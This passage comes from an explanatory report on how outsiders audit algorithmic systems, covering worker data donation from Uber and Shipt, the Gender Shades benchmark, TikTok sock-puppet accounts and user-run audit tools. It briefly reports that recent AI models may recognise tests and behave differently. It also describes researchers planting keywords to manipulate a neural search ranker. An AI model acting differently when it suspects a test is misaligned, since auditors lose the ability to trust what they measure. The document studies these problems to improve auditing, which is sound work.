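They are much worse evidence of how common a harm is. Half of the Hawai'i teachers had personally come across biased output, but they had volunteered for a workshop about AI, so the proportion among all teachers could be quite different. A small workshop can also miss a harm completely. If a harm affects a share *p* of a community, the chance that *n* people chosen at random include at least one who has experienced it is:

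chance of finding the harm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 16 people, the chance of including at least one who has experienced a harm is 97 per cent if the harm affects one person in five, but only 56 per cent if it affects one in 20. An auditor can raise these chances by inviting people who are especially likely to have been harmed, but this makes the group even less useful for estimating how common the harm is.

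Participants may not know what caused a bad result. Some of the Hawai'i teachers wondered whether the stereotypes came from the model or from the way they had phrased their requests. An auditor could find out by sending the model many versions of the same request. Similarly, prison workers said they felt unable to contradict RisCanvi, which could explain why staff so rarely change its results, but staff who agreed with nearly every rating would also rarely change them. An auditor could tell these explanations apart by having staff write down their own rating before they see the program's, then counting how often they abandon their own.

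Interviews can help explain statistics collected by others. Andrés Pueyo and a colleague found that 79 per cent of the 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time. A prison educator told Ara that one reason, which the records could not have shown, is that staff often screen a new prisoner in the first month and then postpone the full assessment if nothing seems wrong.

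### Who takes part, and on what terms

Critics can fairly say that the people in these studies do not represent their communities. All 16 participants in the Queer in AI workshop had technical or policy backgrounds in AI, and the organisers did not collect demographic details, so readers cannot tell which groups of queer people were missing. Prisoners who talk to a rights group may well have more grievances than those who don't.

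This matters little when the aim is to discover harms, since a later test or survey can measure whatever an unusual group has noticed. It matters more when participants choose the remedy, because they are deciding for people who were not there. The Hawai'i teachers agreed that the community should control an auditing tool but disagreed about how. Participants in one workshop favoured oversight by state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and some in a third were interested in letting each school run its own tool. Zhao and colleagues would let any teacher flag a problem and have more experienced community members review it. This draws on the knowledge of those who know more, but someone still has to choose the reviewers. Auditors can at least report how they recruited participants and where participants disagreed, as Zhao and colleagues do.

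Payment is easier to fix. The Hawai'i teachers each received a $40 gift card for an hour of their time. The Eticas procedure has detailed rules on consent but none on paying participants, although Galdon-Clavell and colleagues criticise other methods for shifting the burden of auditing onto individual users. A fee could tempt people to say what the auditor wants to hear, but a fixed sum paid regardless of their answers reduces this risk. But a one-off fee would not cover continuing work. Zhao and colleagues expect their tool to need considerable labour from the community, and some of the teachers already complained of having to double-check everything AI produced.

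A more serious worry is that auditors consult people for show. Zhao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that participatory design can reinforce existing power inequalities when used uncritically. Eticas's main safeguards are to settle the questions with the community, agree in advance what the results are for, and hand over the materials afterwards. The Hawai'i design would keep the teachers' reports and sources on local computers and share them only within a trusted community. Teachers had asked for protection because they feared outsiders would misuse their Hawaiian-language materials.

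It is unclear how far the RisCanvi audit met this standard. Irídia helped shape the method, but Eticas describes the prisoners only as people whose experiences it studied, and does not mention whether they had a say in the questions or recommendations. Prisoners can't easily attend planning meetings, so a rights group may be the best available substitute. Even so, the auditor could ask Irídia to take the draft findings back to some of the prisoners, and could then publish any points they disputed.

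## Audits built on records donated by workers and users

Interviews can establish that a harm happens, but an auditor needs records to find out how often it happens or how much people lose by it. The company holds all the records and seldom shares them, but each worker or user can obtain a small part, such as a pay history or a conversation log, and give it to an auditor. Researchers call this data donation. A few hundred drivers' pay histories can show whether a company has changed how it pays, whereas a single driver's history may reflect only luck.

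### From private records to evidence

Auditors usually find donors through a group the donors already trust, such as a union or a charity. Donors in the European Union and the United Kingdom have a legal right to request their own data from the company. Donors can also take screenshots of what an app shows them, or install a browser extension, a small program that runs alongside a website and passes on what the user submits.

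These routes give donors different amounts of choice over which records they share. An access request returns records from both good and bad weeks, whereas someone taking screenshots can capture only the jobs that made them angry.

The auditor then cleans the records by removing names, correcting misread figures and combining files. Next, the auditor compares different groups, the same person's records before and after a change, or what people received with what a known rule would have given them. Finally, the auditor shows the results to participants, who may know that a column of figures doesn't mean what its label suggests.

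### Shipt's delivery workers

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5 per cent of the value of the goods. During 2020 it moved them to an unpublished formula that was supposed to reflect the effort each order took. Shipt told workers the change was "based on feedback from shoppers like you", according to Gizmodo. Some workers suspected a pay cut and began sending screenshots of their pay to organisers, who typed the figures into a spreadsheet.

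In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the chatbot that replaced the typing. Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, built it with the organisers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports them. The organisers wanted a bot that workers could text, because many had no desktop computer. They also asked workers what worried them about the change and used the answers to decide the audit's questions with the researchers. Anyone who sent in at least ten orders could ask the bot for their average pay and what they would have earned under the old formula.

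Because Shipt had published the old formula, the auditors could compare each order with itself. For goods worth $187.55, the old pay would have been:

$5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07

One worker received $14.00 for such an order, a loss of $5.07. Smaller orders or a quiet week cannot explain a difference calculated this way.

The software that read the screenshots sometimes dropped a digit, turning a $16 payment into $6. Because the auditors assumed that any payment that didn't fit the old formula came from the new one, such an error could look like a pay cut. To limit this, they kept only orders whose pay and tip added up to the recorded total, and left out very large ones. They also dropped workers with fewer than ten orders. These exclusions reduced the data from 5,684 orders by 201 workers to 5,271 orders by 140.

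Under the new formula, average pay rose by 57 cents an order, but about 41 per cent of the workers earned less than they would have under the old one. Half of those lost at least 10 per cent. When Coworker.org published early results in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), it noted that Shipt had insisted average base pay remained "consistent overall". The audit doesn't contradict that statement, since gains for some workers can offset losses for others in an average. The same workers tended to lose week after week, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditors knew little about these workers beyond their pay and location, and could not find out why they lost pay.

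The audit's hourly pay figures are rougher. Calacci and Pentland estimate that 35 per cent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. They counted all the time between a day's first and last deliveries as work, so anyone who took a long break or also worked for another app would seem worse paid than they were.

### Uber's drivers in Britain

Uber used to calculate British fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer had extended it across the country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, partly according to factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

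*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audited the change using records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, donated by 258 drivers. The University of Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data and campaigns and litigates on their behalf. An Oxford research programme paid for the academic work, and foundations supported the non-profit.

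Each driver authorised the non-profit Worker Info Exchange to make an access request. Uber typically sent back 40 to 45 files per driver. The files made little sense without Uber's guide and the drivers' help, and over two years, two of the researchers regularly spent days in the non-profit's office learning what they meant. They then drew simple graphs and discussed them with 15 drivers at a workshop.

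The drivers' comments shaped what the audit measured. Uber counts working time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, in a ruling later upheld by the Supreme Court, also counted time spent waiting for a job. Drivers called the graph based on the tribunal's definition "the real line", so the researchers calculated hourly pay both ways. Drivers also suspected that Uber was keeping more than 25 per cent of fares, that a recruitment drive had lengthened their waits, and that turning down jobs led to fewer offers. The researchers added Uber's share of the fare, waiting time and acceptance rates to the audit.

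| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Fare minus driver's pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Waiting time grew by more than an hour a week after 2022, and in most months since 2023 drivers have spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

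The difference between the median and the mean of Uber's share explains part of the public argument. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the commission had risen from around 25 to 29 per cent, which is the median. Uber had said that its cut was stable, which is true of the mean. But Uber's share of total fares can change even if its mean share per trip does not. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, the mean share is 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger share of higher fares. It took more than half of some fares, while on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

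The rise from £8.47 to £11.70 is less clear evidence about dynamic pricing, because part of it came from the earlier rise in Uber's commission. The £8.47 figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber took only 20 per cent in 2020.

The finding that pay became unpredictable is also doubtful. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge may have lost its value. However, their table shows that a model trained on 2019 trips, long before dynamic pricing, scored 0.83 for 2024, so the very low score for 2023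 may come from the data or models for particular years.

Uber rejected the audit. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), a spokesperson said the company did not recognise the figures, that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that every driver gets a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. The rise in total earnings does not answer the main finding, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or each of them drives for longer. Uber has the records of all its drivers and could publish hourly pay under both definitions.

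Even if the figures are right, they do not prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The recruitment drive that drivers complained about could have lengthened their waits even without dynamic pricing.

### When the biggest losers donate

The 258 donors are a tiny part of Uber's British workforce of about 100,000, and drivers with a grievance may be more likely to donate their records. This could skew the results. For example, if a hypothetical company with 1,000 drivers introduced a pay system that cost day drivers £1 an hour and night drivers £4, and night drivers were much more willing to donate, the donated records would tend to overstate the average loss.

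| | Day drivers | Night drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hourly pay before | £20 | £15 | £19.00 |
| Hourly pay after | £19 | £11 | £17.40 |
| Number who donate | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true average cut is £1.60. An auditor who has only the donors' current records will find that they earn an average of £14.20:

(40 × £19 + 60 × £11) ÷ 100 = £14.20

If the auditor compares this with the company's old average of £19.00, the cut appears to be £4.80, three times its real size. Most of the error arises because night drivers earned less even before the change. If the donors also supply their old records, the auditor can use their own old average of £17.00 instead, and the estimated cut falls to £2.80.

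That is still too high, because people who lost £4 make up 60 per cent of the donors but only 20 per cent of the workforce. Comparing records from before and after the change accounts for differences in what people earned beforehand, but not for the fact that people who lost more were more likely to donate. If the auditor knows how many of the company's drivers work nights, weighting the two groups by their shares of the workforce gives 0.8 × £1 + 0.2 × £4 = £1.60. This works only if the donors in each group lost about as much as the non-donors.

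Binns and colleagues had records for 114 drivers that spanned both the year before and the year after the change. Of these drivers, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell by 8 per cent, from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than in the whole sample, but the whole sample's figures show a fall of 14 per cent. The paper does not state whether the figures for the 114 drivers are adjusted for inflation. If they are not, the real fall was larger than 8 per cent, and more than 93 drivers may have earned less in real terms.

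Selection can also hide losses, because any driver who stopped driving for Uber within a year of the change is missing from the 114, and those who lost the most had the strongest reason to leave.

The researchers compared their donors with other drivers as far as they could. The proportion of men was similar, but 58 per cent of the donors were under 40, compared with 32 per cent of London's licensed private hire drivers, who include drivers for other companies. An earlier study that used Uber's own records found that 52 per cent of Uber drivers were under 40. Age and sex are weak checks, since a sample can match the workforce on both and still contain too many people who lost money.

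A court may soon have to consider this problem. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International brought a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that the claimants hired Oxera, an economics consultancy, which used British and Dutch drivers' data to estimate that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. That period starts two years before the change that Binns and colleagues studied, so the estimate is not a second measurement of that change. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates the pay problem to 2020, when Uber began fixing prices before each trip. Before applying an average loss to every driver, the court would need to know how the drivers Oxera studied came to be in the data.

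### Face scans and life insurance

Open appeals find few donors in some small or hard-to-reach groups. Zurich Insurance Group's Spanish system Azul scans a customer's face through a webcam, estimates the person's age and body mass index and whether they smoke, and uses these estimates to price life insurance. The Eticas Foundation wanted to know whether Azul discriminated against people with Down syndrome. According to Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, Cedown Jerez, an organisation that had supported such people for years, used the trust it had built to recruit participants, who donated their data for the tests.

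An auditor of such a system needs each participant's true age, weight, height and smoking habits as well as the price. Suppose Azul quotes a 30-year-old with Down syndrome the price for a 45-year-old. An auditor who knows the person's true age can trace the higher price to a wrong age estimate and check whether the system makes equally large errors for other 30-year-olds. Without it, the auditor would know only that two people got different prices, which could have an ordinary explanation.

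Galdon-Clavell and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor the results, so their account does not support any conclusion about Zurich's prices.

### Chatbot conversations and what users wanted from them

A pay record includes the outcome that matters to the worker, but a chatbot transcript often doesn't show whether the answer helped the user. A student, for example, may end a conversation because the answer was perfect or because it was useless. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects conversations along with users' judgements of them. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user opens a browser extension, describes the exchange and its purpose, writes how it went, and gives a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. The user also pastes in a link that lets the researchers retrieve the whole transcript.

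In a two-week pilot, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet they failed to achieve their goal in 23.1 per cent of cases. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with a single question and answer. Ojewale and colleagues therefore treat a long conversation as a sign of difficulty, while a company might take it as a sign of engagement. The pilot cannot show whether long conversations themselves lead to failure or whether people need more attempts at harder tasks.

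The failure rate does not apply to ChatGPT use in general. The researchers asked students to report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad, and to leave out private ones, so requests for help with an illness or a relationship are probably underrepresented. They also counted a failure only when the student's comments or score indicated one. This method judges each conversation by the student's own goal, but a student who believed a false answer would have reported a success. An auditor would also have to check the answers to catch such errors.

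The students in the pilot had less say than Uber's drivers did. They judged their own conversations, but the researchers chose the categories for analysing them. The software is open source, so other communities can rewrite the form to suit their own questions.

### Privacy and unequal rights to data

Donated records can reveal a great deal about the donor. Some of the Uber files covered nearly a decade of a person's working life. Staff at Worker Info Exchange first processed the files on a laptop that stayed in their office, then gave the researchers versions with names removed and each driver's ID replaced by a code. The bot used in the Shipt audit told workers the average pay in their area only if at least ten others had registered there. Such measures work less well for some kinds of record, such as photographs of faces, where the person remains recognisable after the name is removed.

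The records may also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as a driver's passengers or a friend whose problems a user discusses with a chatbot. Calacci and Pentland report that in a 2021 court case Uber cited customers' privacy as a reason drivers might not receive full location data. The concern is legitimate, but a company can also use it to withhold evidence, so an auditor might ask for less precise locations instead.

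Where people live affects what they can donate. The British drivers had a legal right to their files, but the United States has no general federal equivalent, and Shipt's workers had to photograph their own pay records. In *FairFare*, an American project, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) likewise built a tool that collects data directly from rideshare drivers. An advantage of collecting data independently is that workers can record things the company doesn't, such as their expenses.

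Even where workers had a legal right to their data, Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before platforms answered its requests. Each platform also decides what its files contain. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing arrived a year later, the field in Uber's files that had recorded the passenger's fare no longer did so, and Binns and colleagues have no figures for Uber's share of the fare in that year. The files also lacked trip ID numbers, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by their times.

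For these reasons, Binns and colleagues also want laws or collective agreements that make platforms disclose such data. New York and Chicago already publish rideshare trip records. A Colorado law that *FairFare* influenced requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. Compulsory disclosure can cover every driver, including those who would not volunteer their records.

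## Tests of a system from outside, by researchers and by ordinary users

Donated records show what a system did to people, but an auditor cannot rerun a driver's month with one detail changed. With black-box access, an auditor can do something close to that by choosing the inputs and comparing the outputs. Both researchers and ordinary users run such tests, which don't require the company's cooperation.

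### Four designs

Each design keeps some conditions fixed so that the auditor can narrow down what made the difference.

| Design | What the auditor does | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched inputs | Submits inputs that differ in one feature, such as the name on a CV | Everything else in the input | The feature may carry other information, as a name can suggest class as well as race |
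| Sock puppets | Runs accounts that differ in one trait, such as age | Location, hours online and the rules for reacting to posts | The accounts can drift apart as each feed adapts |
| Scraping | Has a program collect what a website shows | The search terms and the time of collection | It records what appears, but seldom why |
| Purpose-built benchmark | Gives several systems the same inputs, with known answers | The inputs and the answers | The result may not hold for other kinds of input |

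Matched inputs are the software equivalent of the paired housing tests. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which Wilson and Caliskan took identical CVs, changed only the names and had software rank them against a job description. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor has to submit each version many times and compare the results.

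Sock puppets suit systems that respond to a user's history, because the auditor has to control a whole account, not just one request. Scraping supports more modest claims, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) recommends it for descriptive statements, such as the proportion of search results that contain a certain term, and for comparing results between groups or terms.

### Gender Shades

The best-known purpose-built benchmark comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. In two existing sets of test photographs, 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well overall while failing on darker faces.

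Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries to get a wide range of skin tones and a high share of women. They labelled skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists, and a dermatologist made the final decision. They grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which reduced the effect of placing someone one type too high or low. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones.

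In April and May 2017 they ran every portrait through all three products. The table gives the share of each group that the software labelled with the wrong gender.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the portraits | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
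| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden most of this. It also depends heavily on who is in the photographs. One of the older sets, IJB-A, a US government benchmark, was 4.4 per cent darker women, 16.0 per cent darker men, 20.2 per cent lighter women and 59.4 per cent lighter men. If IBM's software had made errors at the same rate within each group, its overall error rate on that mix would have been:

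0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%

That is less than half the 12.1 per cent it scored on the balanced set, with no improvement in the software.

Image quality could also have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin tones varied most. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker women there and nobody else. South Africa had only about 27 lighter women, so the true error rate for them could have been as high as roughly 10 per cent without producing any errors in the test. That is still less than half the rate for darker women.

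The check makes image quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but it does not prove that skin tone itself caused the errors. The researchers point out that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the products' training data. An outsider who cannot see that data cannot determine the cause. The products also recognised only two genders, so the test could not show how they treated transgender people.

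Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the three companies tested, so the audit was not wholly external by the strictest definitions. But it needed only what a customer could get from Microsoft, and anyone with the portraits could have repeated it until the companies updated their products.

### Advertising to teenagers on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. But the Act counts a video as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer instead, the ban does not apply, even when the platform recommends the influencer's video to a 16-year-old because she likes make-up. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used sock puppets to find out how much this gap matters. An EU recovery programme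 paid for part of the work.

They created pairs of accounts, one with a birth date that made the user 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and the same single interest, connected through Germany, and ran at the same time. They kept the age gap small to separate the effect of being a legal minor from the effect of older people's different tastes.

On the first day, each account searched for videos on its topic. A language model read the titles and descriptions, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched. For the next ten days, in December 2025, it spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, reacting to matching videos in the same way and skipping the rest. A second model then examined three frames from each video to classify it as one of the following:

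- a formal advertisement, which TikTok had labelled as paid promotion
- a disclosed advertisement, which the creator had labelled as a partnership or as promotion of their own brand
- an undisclosed advertisement, with signs such as a discount code but no label
- an ordinary video

Two researchers checked a sample of 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification in about 90 per cent of cases.

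The six accounts in the final analysis received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were advertising of some kind. The minors' accounts received 28 formal advertisements, against 515 for the adults' accounts. The minors' accounts also received 237 commercial videos outside the Act's definition, and creators had labelled 14 of those.

To measure profiling, Solarova and colleagues calculated how many of an account's advertisements matched its interest, then subtracted the share on the same topic that other accounts of the same age group had seen. Without the subtraction, a topic that is simply common on TikTok would look like profiling. For the minors' disclosed and undisclosed advertisements, the results were:

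| Minor's interest | Advertisements that matched it | Same topic, other two minors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) | 86 points |
| Fitness | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) | 84 points |
| Gaming | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 (0%) | 93 points |

The adults' differences for the same kinds of advertisement ranged from 60 to 87 points, so TikTok's feed tailored these videos to minors at least as closely as to adults.

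This does not show that TikTok targets advertising specifically, since an account that likes only gaming videos would get a feed full of them anyway, and some would be commercial. That hardly matters for the legal argument, because the feed still used a minor's apparent interests to choose commercial videos. The ban was supposed to prevent this, but the law did not cover it. Other EU rules forbid hidden advertising, but none specifically requires platforms to detect it or to stop profiling minors for it. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to make platforms add missing labels.

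Their conclusion that TikTok obeys the existing ban is less secure, because it rests on those 28 formal advertisements. Three of the seven that the gaming minor saw were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 that the other minors saw. The paper's table marks this difference as statistically significant, but the numbers are too small for a reliable conclusion, as stated in the paper's text. If the minors' interests made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 8 per cent of the time.

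The comparison between ages also depends on only one account per age for each interest. The adult fitness account saw 2,341 videos and the younger one 876, mainly because the adult's videos were much shorter. Some of that difference may come from age and some from the feeds diverging after a chance early recommendation. Running two identical 16-year-old accounts side by side would have shown how far feeds diverge when age is the same. The problem also appeared in a fourth pair, interested in politics, whose feeds came to contain so much AI-generated satire and news of Pakistani politics that neither the model nor the researchers could classify the videos reliably. The team dropped the pair.

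### Users who run their own tests

Ordinary users sometimes run matched-input tests without calling them audits. In September 2020, Twitter users began posting pictures that contained a Black face and a white face to see which the site's automatic cropping would keep in the preview. *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, describes the method as posting the same content several times under different conditions and watching how the platform reacts. *Anyone Can Audit!*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, reports that the cropping software tended to favour white faces and women. Twitter had tested the software for racial and gender bias before release and apparently found none.

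The Twitter users could test their suspicion with a few pictures. A filter that scores comments for toxicity is harder to test this way, because one odd score is weak evidence and few people want to rate thousands of comments. People also disagree about what is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

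Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to deal with both problems. It compares one person's opinions with the scores of Perspective API, a filter that publishers such as *The New York Times* use to moderate comments. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the procedure:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the borderline.
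2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a small model to predict how this user would rate thousands of other comments.
3. The user picks a topic, or creates one by typing in related words. A chart shows where the filter's scores are higher or lower than the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user reads comments on which the two differ, selects examples and writes down why the filter's score seems wrong.
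5. The tool assembles these into a report that the user can send to the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The second step works because many other people have already rated the comments used to train the filter. Put simply, the tool gives more weight to people whose ratings resemble the user's. If those people gave a joke containing a reclaimed slur 1 out of 5, the tool predicts that the user would rate it about 1 too. If the filter's score is equivalent to 4, the chart shows the joke as one the filter may be flagging unfairly.

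This kind of audit requires more than black-box access because the auditor needs each rater's separate scores. Stanford HAI notes that an outside organisation could host one without the company's agreement, but would first have to obtain a suitable dataset.

Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 17 people who had no technical background. Working independently, the participants found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention. For example, the filter missed veiled hate that reinforced stigma and flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to it in any context.

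An IndieLabel report is evidence that somebody disagrees with the filter, and the developer still has to decide whose view should prevail. The report is also only as reliable as the predictions it is based on. A user who forwarded the chart without reading the comments would be reporting a model's prediction of their own opinions.

Other researchers have helped users test image generators. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people spent three weeks using a tool with a page that shows the results of two prompts side by side. They spent 83 per cent of their auditing time on that page and often noticed a harm only when they compared the results, much as in a matched-input test. One participant reported a difference as "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan".

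Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, asked 17 teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. The teenagers drew on their hobbies, their identities and their knowledge of fast-moving trends. They tried again after a 15-minute lesson on AI and fairness, and their ideas about what to test were better developed. The lesson may have helped, but so may the practice from the first round, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson. The participants were also not typical teenagers, since most were girls and 14 of the 17 listed some experience with computing or AI tools.

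### A planted fault in search results

Researchers find it hard to tell which faults a group of users has missed in a real system, because nobody has a complete list of them. Rezk and colleagues avoided this problem by building a search engine over Wikipedia and planting a fault in it. They held three workshops at the University of Glasgow in late 2025 with 21 people and paid each person £40.

The participants first searched for "famous doctor" with a keyword-matching program, which gave poor results. They then ran the same search with MonoT5, a neural network that reorders results by meaning, and got mostly biographies. The keyword program scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1 on a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how near the top the relevant results appear. But the participants noticed that the doctors in MonoT5's results were mostly European men.

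Rezk and colleagues present the lack of women as something that expert metrics overlook. Their figures support only the narrower claim that measures of relevance overlook it, because they calculated no other kind. Specialists also measure how much exposure a ranking gives to different groups, and one of those measures could have detected the problem.

For the last task, the researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney. This exploited a known weakness in MonoT5 and moved the biography from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The screen showed only those five. The participants knew they were there to audit the system, but they initially accepted the list as genuine. They questioned the biography only after the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely.

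The researchers' explanation is that the participants had come to trust MonoT5 after its earlier success. That is plausible, and several participants said afterwards that they had expected AI to be wiser. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so they all saw MonoT5 do well before they saw the planted result. The participants might also have been tired, or have known too little about Tylenol to find a stray name suspicious. A second group that started with the planted result could help to separate these explanations.

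An audit by users can miss an obvious fault, so one that finds no faults is weak evidence that a system is sound. Organisers could estimate how much a group overlooks by planting a few known faults.

AI assistance may widen users' search for failures without solving this problem. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. With help, their average success rate in provoking failures rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

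Users in these studies found things that earlier experts had not reported, which is a good reason to involve them. But no study compared users and professional auditors on the same system with the same amount of time, so we don't know which group would find more.

### Cause, realism and change

Unlike testimony, a controlled test can isolate a cause. A Twitter user who suspected the cropping software of favoring white faces could swap the two faces in a picture and post it again. If the preview followed the white face, position could not explain the crop.

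Inputs controlled in this way are artificial and can make a system look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. Buolamwini and Gebru used posed, well-lit portraits and expected more errors on everyday photographs. The TikTok accounts probably made the feed look worse than it is for real teenagers, because each account pursued a single interest without exception, whereas a real teenager's mixed tastes would give the feed a weaker signal.

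Audit results also go out of date. The TikTok figures describe one feed in one country over ten days, and a change to the recommendation system could make them obsolete without anyone outside the company knowing. Solarova and colleagues have published their analysis code and plan to repeat the audit, which is the best remedy available to an outsider. Recent AI models are also harder to audit because they often identify an interaction as a possible test and may behave differently when they do.

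Some harms never appear in a system's output. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of American police forces which found that officers were more likely to subject African Americans to face recognition searches. More accurate software would not correct this disparity, and testing the software on any set of portraits could not reveal it. Similarly, counting the beauty advertisements in a 16-year-old's feed does not measure how they affect her self-image.

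Chatbots that adapt to each user pose a similar problem. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how people interact with these tools. An auditor who opens a new account and asks one question cannot see what the same chatbot tells someone who has confided in it for six months, and that person's own records may be the only way to find out.

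## One kind of system audited several ways: child-welfare screening

Few of the systems discussed so far have had more than one or two audits, so it is hard to tell how much a finding depends on the auditor's method. But ethicists, evaluators, computer scientists and civil liberties campaigners have studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at least eight times, mostly using Allegheny County's own records. The county, which is in Pennsylvania and includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

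### What the tool predicts

The county must investigate every report of child abuse. For other reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, hotline staff can "screen in" the report, which starts an investigation, or "screen out" the report, which closes it. The tool's score affects only these discretionary reports, which made up 79 per cent of the total in 2017 (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*).

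The screener reads the allegations, looks up the family's history and then runs the tool. The tool draws on linked county records, including earlier child-welfare reports, jail and juvenile probation records, and behavioural health records. It estimates the probability that the authorities will remove each child from home within two years. The first version also estimated the chance of another report. The tool turns the removal probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of the children in the test data. The screener sees only the household's highest score, or a label based on it.

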